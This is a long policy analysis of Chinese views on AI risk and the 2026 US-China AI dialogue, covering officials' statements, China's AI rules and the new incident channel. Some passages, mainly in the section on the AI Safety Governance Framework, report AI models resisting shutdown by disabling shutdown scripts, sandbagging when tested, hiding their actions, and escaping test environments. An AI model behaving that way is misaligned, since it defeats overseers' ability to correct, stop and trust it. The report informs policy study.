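Chen's list gives less support than one might expect to a second summary of Beijing's view, in which the main danger is that the United States will use AI against China.

| Risk | Who causes it, in Chen's account | Does a foreign state use AI against China? |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces and people with ulterior motives | Possibly, but he names no state |
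| Cyberattacks | Some countries and organisations | They are able to, but he alleges no particular attack |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless Chinese users | Yes, to collect data |
| Technology monopoly | "Relevant countries" | No, they withhold technology |
| Social governance | Nobody in particular | No |
| Warfare | Any military that masters the technology | No, his example is the war with Iran |

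Chen counts foreign states among the culprits in three of the six risks: cyberattacks, espionage and technology monopoly. Espionage is the only one for which he says outright that they already use AI against China. Chinese users share the blame for leaks, and Chinese citizens may be among those who spread rumours. He names the United States only twice in the list, as the home of the two companies whose models he cites and as a party to the war with Iran.

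A simple count understates how much of the article is about Washington, though, because most readers in China would understand Chen's "relevant countries" to mean the United States. Bloomberg concludes that he sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry, and the United States is central to at least the last three.

Chen gave similar warnings in earlier writing. In 2023, he warned in the same magazine about AI-driven cognitive warfare and called online rumours the most prevalent hazard, according to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in 2025 he accused certain countries of suppressing China's cyber technology industry and trying to block its international cooperation, which he called the greatest external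 risk to China's cybersecurity. In April 2026, he described military AI as a front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

The belief that rivals use technology to hold China back is several years older than the AI talks, and a few friendly meetings are unlikely to remove it. It has some basis, since the United States restricts chip sales and Kuo reports that its military used AI against Iran. Chen offers no evidence of an American AI attack on China, but he sees the United States as able to use AI against China and as already using its lead to keep China behind.

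### How far Chen speaks for Xi

Chen is a senior Party official as well as a minister, and Caixin, which published the opening of his article, gives his title as Party secretary and minister of state security. His ministry reports to the Party's top political-legal body, according to Martin. He presents the article as a study of Xi's instructions and published it in another agency's magazine, so he is less likely to have been expressing a private view. His complaint about monopolies also echoes Xi's objection, in a July speech, to stretching the idea of national security. He is clearly stating the leadership's position when he gives priority to political security, since the State Council does the same in its white paper.

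Chen's warning is weaker evidence of how the leadership ranks the dangers of AI. His ministry deals with spies, saboteurs and subversives, so it will tend to see AI as a tool they use. More monitoring and closer coordination between departments would also probably give his ministry more to do.

Other official and semi-official publications in China warn about loss of control. In August, People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, published Xue Lan and Chen Ying's *以丰富国际公共产品供给引领人工智能全球治理*, which warned of AI systems that depart from human intentions and that people cannot stop in time. It said that in certain experiments, mostly simulations, AI systems had deceived people, evaded intervention and tried to protect themselves. The day after the security minister's article, the Cyberspace Administration itself released guidance that names loss of control as a core risk. Americans who read only the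 minister's article would therefore underestimate how much Chinese officials share their concern about this danger.

In the same days, the Foreign Ministry sent a third message, a charge of fearmongering. This is compatible with Chen's article if Beijing thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger of a machine takeover while Americans neglect the dangers China faces. But it means that neither ministry's statements fully describe Chinese policy on their own.

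The best evidence of Chen's influence on the talks is that the two governments agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel within two weeks of his article. He either did not object to these measures or objected and was overruled.

### What political security rules out

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read the article as setting a red line before the talks. He told the New York Times that Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission. In his view, Chen was telling Chinese technology companies and foreign rivals that China will never trade political security or data sovereignty (its control over data within its borders) for international safety agreements.

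Chan, quoted in the same report, thought Chen was describing a much broader change in the risks China faces. Earlier Chinese warnings had concerned particular products. In July, for example, the industry ministry said it had found a security risk in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Chan said China has many weak points, should use AI to repair them and defend itself, and needs to move faster.

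Gao and Chan could both be right. Chen's passages on political security and monopolies fit Gao's reading, while his passages on cyberattacks and leaks and his proposal for early warning fit Chan's. Gao's reading requires a larger inference, because Chen listed risks without setting conditions for the talks and probably wrote the article before anyone knew what the talks would cover. Still, Gao is probably right that political security is the priority, since a government that puts it first in its national doctrine is unlikely to bargain over it.

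Whether that blocks an agreement depends on its terms. China would have to give up some control if an agreement let American inspectors into its data centres, opened its market to uncensored foreign chatbots or required it to hand over users' data. Without such concessions, the two governments could still warn each other about an AI agent that has escaped into a power company's network. They could also discuss how hackers use AI to find security flaws, although each would withhold the flaws its own spies rely on.

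Chinese negotiators could instead ask for help with political security, such as a mutual promise not to use AI for propaganda, but that would be much harder to agree on. The two governments might both renounce forged videos of each other's leaders, because a fake announcement of war could endanger both countries. But American officials could hardly promise to suppress whatever Beijing considers harmful, because much of it is accurate reporting or political speech that American law protects. Even a promise not to forge videos would be hard to verify, since people who spread forgeries hide behind false accounts, and a government accused of making one could blame someone else.

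## Xi's call for human control and China's own AI rules

Chen Yixin left loss of control off his list of risks in September, but Xi had publicly warned of it two months earlier. On 17 July he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI gathering, and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". If he meant what American researchers mean by that phrase, the two governments share at least one fear unrelated to Party rule or to each other. Chinese regulators have since described the danger in some detail, but they still require little of Chinese companies to address it.

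### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi made four points, about open development, safety, cultural diversity and global governance. On safety, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays "always under human control", according to the official translation (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). He mentioned loss of control near the end.

In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. His warning in January, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, was about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches. She thinks officials could treat the safety of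 the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but that this is harder now.

Arcesati is not sure that Xi shares the fears of foreign safety researchers. Chinese policy has long called for "controllable" AI, which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds a clue in his reference to "inherent and secondary risks". In September, a Chinese standards committee published guidance that counts models that deceive their testers among the inherent risks and AI that escapes human control among the secondary ones. But it also counts factual errors and biased training data as inherent risks, so Xi's phrase covers the researchers' fears without singling them out.

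Right after calling for human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) connects this to the American limits on chip exports, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. China does not practise this restraint itself, since its own idea of national security extends to political rumours. Xi's objection also links safety to chips, two issues that the negotiators have so far kept separate.

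### A global organisation based in Shanghai

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as cooperation and global governance that keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

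Most of these governments have no frontier laboratory and worry more about getting access to AI than about slowing it down. Xi offered them 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, centres for applying AI in six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, thinks such offers matter to countries that fear being excluded from the AI economy. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and told the conference that every nation needed a seat at the table.

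WAICO suits China because China is the host and main donor, and many members would sympathise with its complaints about export controls. In talks with Washington, by contrast, it faces a richer rival that leads in chips. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies had little success, and wants to see a broader range of members before calling this one a success.

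WAICO can do little about the dangers that American and Chinese laboratories create, because the United States is not a founding member. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. She also writes that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for its dialogue with Washington as of early September, and that the Americans had therefore shaped many of the proposed topics.

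### What the rules require

China's rules for AI products that reach the public are among the strictest in the world. Kyle Chan describes them in *China is scared of AI*, an essay written before the September summit (Chan). Developers must register most new public-facing models with the government, and the models must pass many tests before release. Companies must label AI-generated content, and other rules limit how humanlike a chatbot can be.

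According to Chan, these rules mostly address political and social harm. Officials do not want deepfakes of leaders, the "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, chatbots that make people emotionally dependent, or anything that could set off a mass movement against the Party.

Registration applies to public-facing models, so it does little about a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to build a better one, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin.

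Newer measures come closer to loss of control, but most of them do not yet bind anyone.

| Measure | Status in September 2026 | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing | In force | Register public models and pass tests before release |
| Labelling | In force | Mark AI-generated content |
| Humanlike chatbots | In force | Keep to limits on how humanlike they are |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued in May | Get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
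| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Follow its recommendations voluntarily |
| Safety standard for agents | In drafting, to become mandatory | Not yet settled |
| Cybercrime law | Draft | Monitor models and prevent their use to write malicious code |
| Broader AI legislation | Under study | Not yet settled |

Three agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued the policy on AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and says that users should keep the final decision. The policy's duties are so general that a company can always claim to have improved its ability to stop a misbehaving agent. The mandatory national standard could make them precise enough to enforce. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing and Singapore, told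 Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

OpenClaw, the agent that Chen mentioned, helped prompt this work. It spread quickly in China in early 2026, and officials warned that it could expose users to data leaks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* credits OpenClaw with making agent safety a national concern. Researchers at Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group published a security framework for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute built a tool to audit it.

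NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* describes the draft cybercrime law, which would go further by making companies responsible for how others use their models. But the law addresses misuse by people and would not by itself deal with an agent that attacks a network on its own initiative.

### The framework's warning about self-improving AI

The fullest official Chinese account of loss of control is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, developed it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not a law, but it can indicate which standards will follow. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, October 2025) described the previous edition as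 a roadmap for standards.

The committee has treated the danger as less hypothetical with each edition. In 2024 it could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In the preface to the 2026 edition, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating through recursive self-improvement. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

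The committee also describes incidents reported by the industry. Some models refused to shut down when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. These failures would be familiar to American safety researchers. The Straits Times reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

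But the committee also calls innovation the first priority, and its list of safety risks includes countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips and software. A company could follow all of this guidance and still train more capable models as fast as its chips allow.

### What companies do not have to test or publish

Chinese law does not require testing whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, NDTV reports. This gap is odd because China's system already tests public models before release, such weapons would threaten China as much as any country, and testing for them would not require the Party to give up any control. The most likely explanation is that officials built the system around speech and social stability and have not yet extended it.

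Companies also publish less safety information than outsiders would need. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. Some of the other five may have tested their models without publishing the results, and the count doesn't show how demanding the published tests were. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, runs a regular programme of AI safety evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) highlights tests covering AI smartphones, the security of coding models and platforms for developing models. These tests have little to do with weapons or AI agents escaping human control.

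Some AI companies outside China also have poor safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to three companies: China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Washington could hardly refuse talks over the duties missing from China's rules, because the White House accord with American companies is voluntary too.

### Why runaway AI seems distant in Beijing

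Chan's explanation for this limited action starts with computing power. The leading American companies are intent on using AI to build better AI, and some of their leaders think humans may soon lose control of the process. Chinese companies are working on the same thing, but they have fewer advanced chips and progress more slowly, so they believe such a loss of control is still far off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. Chan asks why those policymakers would accept a slowdown if they see no imminent crisis, particularly when Chinese companies are trying to catch up.

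This would explain why Beijing puts more effort into securing chips and spreading AI through the economy than into building superhuman machines. But a chip shortage in China can delay a takeoff only in Chinese laboratories. If one began in California, China would face the consequences without having had any say in it. The shortage may also weaken China's protection against risks from its own models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists safety evaluation among the kinds of work for which China lacks access to leading chips.

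Chan wrote his essay just after the new framework appeared, and the framework's preface only partly fits his account. The preface says that self-improvement has already begun, which officials would have little reason to write if they thought it was remote. They may believe that it has started but will take a long time to become dangerous. Chan does see limited signs of growing concern, including Xi's remark and state media's wide coverage of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

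Another reason is confidence in the state's power. Lily Kuo writes in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that officials in Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and detaining those responsible. Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, told Kuo that leaders who can cut off a whole city's electricity are unlikely to fear something inside a computer, according to *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, Hürriyet's Turkish account of the same report.

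Those powers would help against an agent running in one Chinese data centre, but would be of little use once it had copied itself to servers abroad, which Chinese police cannot switch off. They also depend on someone noticing in time, which is harder if models hide what they are doing.

Hürriyet also reports a cultural explanation. A Chinese blogger compared Western fears to *Frankenstein* and said Chinese culture has no such tradition. Liang Fang of Concordia said Chinese people tend to see AI as a companion that comes from nature, like everything else. This may help to explain public attitudes, but it is a poor guide to policy, since the committee's own warning about machines that escape control resembles those Western fears.

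### "Fear marketing"

Some Chinese media call the American warnings "fear marketing", a way for American companies to protect their position by frightening governments and customers. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposal from Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

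The suspicion is partly reasonable, and Vance has voiced a similar one about the same companies. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and rules that only rich laboratories can afford to follow would hurt Chinese challengers. But the companies' commercial motives do not explain why Chinese regulators list many of the same dangers.

Chinese media have also reported the warnings without mocking them. A translation by Cowhig shows that on 10 September the website Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Three days later, Global Times attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". Global Times may have treated the two differently because the researchers were describing a danger, while a slowdown would have deprived Chinese companies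 of their chance to catch up.

The Foreign Ministry's statements also suggest that Beijing is willing to acknowledge the danger of AI as long as nobody asks it to slow down. A day after accusing American executives of fearmongering, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the speed of AI made it more important to strengthen safeguards against loss of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

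### MIRI's more hopeful reading

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, takes a more hopeful view. Its July memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), argues that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017.

MIRI supports this by quoting officials of several ranks. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries. The memo also covers scientists who help lead China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA. One, Zeng Yi, has told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and signed a call to pause giant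 AI experiments. Another, Andrew Yao, has warned of existential risks.

MIRI's strongest point is that Chinese officials were talking about runaway AI well before the current negotiations. They therefore did not invent the concern to please Trump or to answer Amodei.

But MIRI quotes selectively to suit its case. It includes Xi's call for human control but omits his next sentence, the complaint about national security. The scientists' warnings are the most alarming in the memo, but scientists do not decide what Chinese laboratories may build. The officials mostly ask for governance through the United Nations or a broad global framework. Trump rejects that kind of governance, so Beijing can call for it with little risk that Washington will accept.

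### What costs Beijing something

Xi conceded almost nothing by calling for human control. He accepted no limit on any Chinese model, and the phrase is broad enough for officials to say that existing policy already satisfies it. His objection to stretching the concept of national security would benefit China if Washington heeded it. WAICO costs money, but the spending brings China influence and customers more than it improves safety. The framework's warning about self-improvement is a slightly larger concession, because it makes American warnings on the same subject harder to dismiss as marketing.

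Registration and testing are expensive for Chinese companies, but Beijing would want them even if nobody feared runaway AI, so they are weak evidence of how seriously it takes that danger. The agent standard and the cybercrime law would be better evidence if Beijing adopted strict versions of them, because they would burden Chinese companies to prevent harms that American officials also fear.

The hardest test is open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify their parameters, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with a copy on their own machines. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards and that developers cannot fix every copy. But Xi promoted open source in the same speech in which he warned about loss of control, and Schaefer thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. So holding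 back the most capable models would be a real sacrifice. Arcesati mentions media reports that some restrictions may be coming, but says it is unclear whether the motive is safety or fear of leaking know-how.

Requiring tests of whether AI models can help people make chemical or biological weapons would be a much smaller step. China could add this requirement to its existing testing system without an agreement or a concession from Washington. American officials could read the rule, and American laboratories could download and test any model whose weights a Chinese company publishes. They could not do this with models that Chinese companies keep private, and recursive self-improvement would first appear in those models.

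## The Beijing summit and misuse by terrorists and criminals

The United States returned to AI talks with China in May 2026 partly out of fear that terrorists and criminals would misuse AI. The two governments had previously held only one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

### Why Geneva had no second round

Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, led the American delegation in Geneva. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial expert talks between the two countries, the Americans concentrated on the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side criticised American restrictions on its AI industry.

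MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, write that the talks drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Some Americans complained of this privately at the time. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* spreads the blame more widely, describing the whole channel as the work of generalist diplomats and security officials, with technical expertise "sorely lacking". This account better fits what is known of the American leaders, Chhabra and Center. Both held policy posts and neither ran an agency that tests AI models, though they may have brought specialists with them.

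The change of president probably did more to prevent a second round than the mismatch in who attended the first. The mismatch explains a poor meeting, but governments can send different people the next time. Julian Gewirtz, who was Biden's senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vance and other senior officials in the new administration openly mocked AI safety. The Asia Society adds that the channel was easy to lose because no agency with both technical staff and authority over AI took part.

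Gewirtz says Chinese officials were also reluctant at first and rebuffed the Americans, partly because they resented export controls. They became willing to talk when they saw that the world expected the two leading powers to act and that they had little to lose by talking.

### How Mythos changed minds in Washington

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. Gewirtz thinks Anthropic's briefings on Mythos persuaded the administration that dangerous abilities already existed and that these abilities left the United States exposed. On 24 April, a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi.

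Bessent had a practical reason to care about Mythos. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses in their software and planned to do the same with smaller banks, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He also expected Google and OpenAI to make similar leaps.

But repairing American banks and restricting American models would not be enough if a Chinese company soon built a comparable model. That spring Amodei estimated that China's best systems were six to twelve months behind Mythos. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their models. As Geopolitechs points out, if Washington restricted access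 to powerful models and Beijing did not, terrorists and criminals could get the same abilities from Chinese ones. American companies would also lose ground if they alone had to wait for safety reviews.

The evidence that Mythos caused the change is mostly the timing and the judgement of people outside the administration, including Gewirtz. Administration officials told Reuters that they wanted channels of communication to avoid accidental conflict, and a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai cites their explanation. Mythos probably explains the urgency better than it explains the whole decision.

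It also affected policy at home. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Security agencies and CAISI then use a classified benchmark to test what the models can do in a cyberattack. MacCarthy and Schonander think the order gave American negotiators a testing process of their own to describe in the talks.

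### What the two governments agreed in May

Trump and Xi held their main meeting in Beijing on 14 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

China confirmed the AI talks five days after the meeting. Answering a question from state television, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had had "constructive exchanges on AI" and had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). He gave no agenda or date and did not mention terrorists or criminals.

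The American account comes from Bessent, who said in his CNBC interview in Beijing, "We're gonna set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the models. The Greek business site Insider reported that the two governments had signed a protocol, although the same article quotes Bessent speaking of it in the future tense. The word "protocol" may have caused the mistake, because in diplomacy it often means a signed text, while Bessent seems to have meant a procedure.

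Later events confirm that nobody signed a protocol in May. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks, but he did not announce the formal dialogue until September. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that defining shared protocols was still the next step at that point. Bessent listed the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors among the threats the protocols should cover.

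In May the two governments agreed to talk. The Americans named a subject, and Beijing did not publicly object to it. Sheehan had guessed before the summit that Washington was the one pushing for the discussion.

### A danger with a third party to blame

Misuse by terrorists or criminals is an easy subject for both governments because neither has to accept blame for it. It fits Trump's habit of describing AI risk as somebody "doing something bad" whom the government can jail, and Chen Yixin's warning that AI lets attackers do more with less skill and money. Neither leader has to believe that a machine might take over. Companies can also keep building more capable models while they check their customers, block dangerous requests and test their models for dangerous knowledge.

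Chinese scholars who favour talks make similar arguments. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian warns that small groups or individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao describes the two countries as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors, partly because AI could help terrorist organisations.

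It is unclear how much Chinese officials worry about such misuse. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan offered what he called a half-baked idea: the United States sees itself as a target for terrorists worldwide, while Beijing thinks of terrorists as domestic and from one ethnic group, and the foreigners it fears are the American government. Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, both rejected this. Gewirtz said that the Party plans obsessively for the worst case and had probably worried less about AI-made weapons because it doubted that AI added much to existing ways of making them. Schneider added that people in China cannot freely discuss terrorism or organised crime in public, so their silence proves little. Gewirtz's explanation leaves more room for cooperation than Sheehan's, because evidence of what new models can do could change Beijing's mind.

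If Sheehan is right about whom Beijing regards as a terrorist, though, the two governments should not agree on lists of people. If Beijing called a Uyghur activist abroad a terrorist, Washington could not ask American companies to cut him off on that basis. A protocol covering acts, such as making a pathogen or shutting down a hospital's computers, would avoid this problem.

Bessent's stated aim of keeping the most advanced models away from non-state actors entirely would also require that nobody publish them for download, and China would have to give up much of its strategy for spreading its technology. The US government has not asked its own companies to stop publishing models, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value". The subject is easy only as long as the two governments discuss how to test models and police their users, and let each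 country decide which models to publish.

### Biological weapons

The Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest topic for a first technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to have them. Chinese officials have already acknowledged the risk in the 2025 edition of TC260's safety framework, which covers the misuse of AI for such weapons.

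The two sides could tell each other which kinds of help from a model they consider dangerous, how they judge whether an answer would help a beginner, and how well their filters work. American practice in the nuclear field suggests how to do this without giving away secrets. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret environment, whether Anthropic's models would help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The agency and the company also built classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous requests, and other developers are getting the method through an industry group.

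A test can reveal how to build the weapon it tests for, so both governments would hold back the questions and the correct answers. China and the United States have advanced laboratories and would learn little about weapons from a general description of a test. The greater danger is that a detailed description leaks to someone without such a laboratory.

The Americans would probably give more than they received at first. Sheehan says Chinese companies' tests for these dangers are far behind those of the leading American laboratories. He thinks Chinese companies, already burdened with compulsory checks, have little interest in voluntary ones, while lightly regulated American companies have put more effort into them. The United States would still benefit from helping, since a terrorist anywhere could use a Chinese model that its developer had failed to test.

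### Cyberattacks

Criminal hacking is harder to discuss because both governments hack as well. Spies and criminals can use the same flaws in widely used software, and a government that learns of a flaw can repair its own systems and attack those of others. In early May most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired. The National Security Agency, one of the main American centres of expertise, both defends networks and breaks into them. The Asia Society says Chinese operations against American infrastructure have made the subject especially sensitive.

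The two governments could still share a lot of information about criminals. They could exchange the methods of ransomware gangs (criminals who lock a victim's data and demand payment), advice for banks and hospitals, and the signs AI companies use to recognise a customer preparing an attack. Each could also tell the other about flaws that already have a fix, but neither would share unfixed flaws or working attack programs. The Americans would also keep their classified benchmark secret, because knowing what level of ability worries them would help an attacker infer what their defences can withstand.

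They would also withhold the model itself. By July, Anthropic's programme giving defenders early access to Mythos had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of them were Chinese, and Amodei had turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. After the September summit, Trump said of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

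Such secrecy can also harm Americans. Schneider imagines that by the time a Chinese laboratory matches Mythos, the rest of the world has repaired its software and China has the most vulnerabilities left to exploit. Criminals then hold Chinese water treatment plants to ransom. Criminals who learn on Chinese targets can attack American ones next.

Both sides distrust joint testing, though it might seem a way around the secrecy. Chinese researchers say they cannot properly assess a model without access to it, and some in Washington hear this as a request for American technology. Some Chinese experts fear that joint tests would let American spies study Chinese companies. Their fear has some basis, because former US officials recommend the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security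 interests*.

### How to run the talks

Most of the plans that analysts published in 2026 would start with a few shared dangers. They differ on whether to bargain, who should take part and how soon to expect results.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts from government agencies meet often to compare how they test for cyberattacks, weapons and dangerous errors, such as faulty code in critical infrastructure. Neither government would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing its own. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, goes further and wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines, including for cyber operations and use by non-state actors.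 MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines might come later, once the two sides have restored a minimum of trust.

Their plan is the easiest to start and would survive a dispute over chips better than a negotiated deal would. But a government could attend every meeting without changing anything.

The Asia Society expects a slower, layered process that takes at least one to two years. Expert bodies would discuss testing, while diplomats and security officials would supervise them and agree on narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cyber and biological misuse. Better-matched delegations, which MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, would not be enough, because neither government has an institution that both understands frontier models and has authority over them.

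In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but it cannot block a release. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. China has no equivalent agency. Its AI safety institute, CnAISDA, is a network that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. The Chinese Foreign Ministry can send diplomats, but it lacks technical staff and does not have the rank to direct the security and industry ministries.

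The September arrangement supports much of this concern. Bessent and He Lifeng have access to their presidents, which the experts lack, but neither works mainly on AI. They will need people from CAISI and its closest Chinese counterparts to take part if the discussion is to get beyond general concern.

Chinese scholars also want cooperation to be on equal terms. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan's centre for AI governance, wants reciprocity, with each side sharing its methods for testing models and reporting incidents. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. She also wants the talks to keep to high-risk subjects, so that security does not become an excuse for restricting open models or scientific exchange. Developing countries, she adds, should have a say in global rules. MacCarthy and Schonander would also protect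 open models but would leave wider international cooperation for later.

Her first condition conflicts with what Bessent said on the day of the summit, when he spoke of putting "US best practices, US values" into the models and then rolling those out to the world. Cai could hardly accept that as an exchange between equals, and Chinese officials would struggle to present it at home as anything but American rules.

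In the biological case, each government could test its own country's models with its own secret questions, then tell the other how it chose the questions and what kinds of failure it found. This would satisfy both Cai, who wants an exchange in both directions, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who want one without a bargain. Each government would need to find people who run such tests and permit them to discuss their work.

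## The channel for reporting AI incidents

A warning that an AI agent has broken into a foreign power company has to arrive within hours, before the victim decides who attacked it, whereas the United States and China can take months to find the right experts for talks about testing. The White House announced the channel for such warnings in a single sentence after Xi's state visit in September 2026, and by mid-November neither government had publicly explained how it would work.

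### What the two governments announced

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China announced the same results on Saturday. The American wording in the table comes from quotations in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and Khaleej Times. The Chinese wording comes from quotations in The Straits Times and, for terminology, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

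| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Talks | A US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits | A China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

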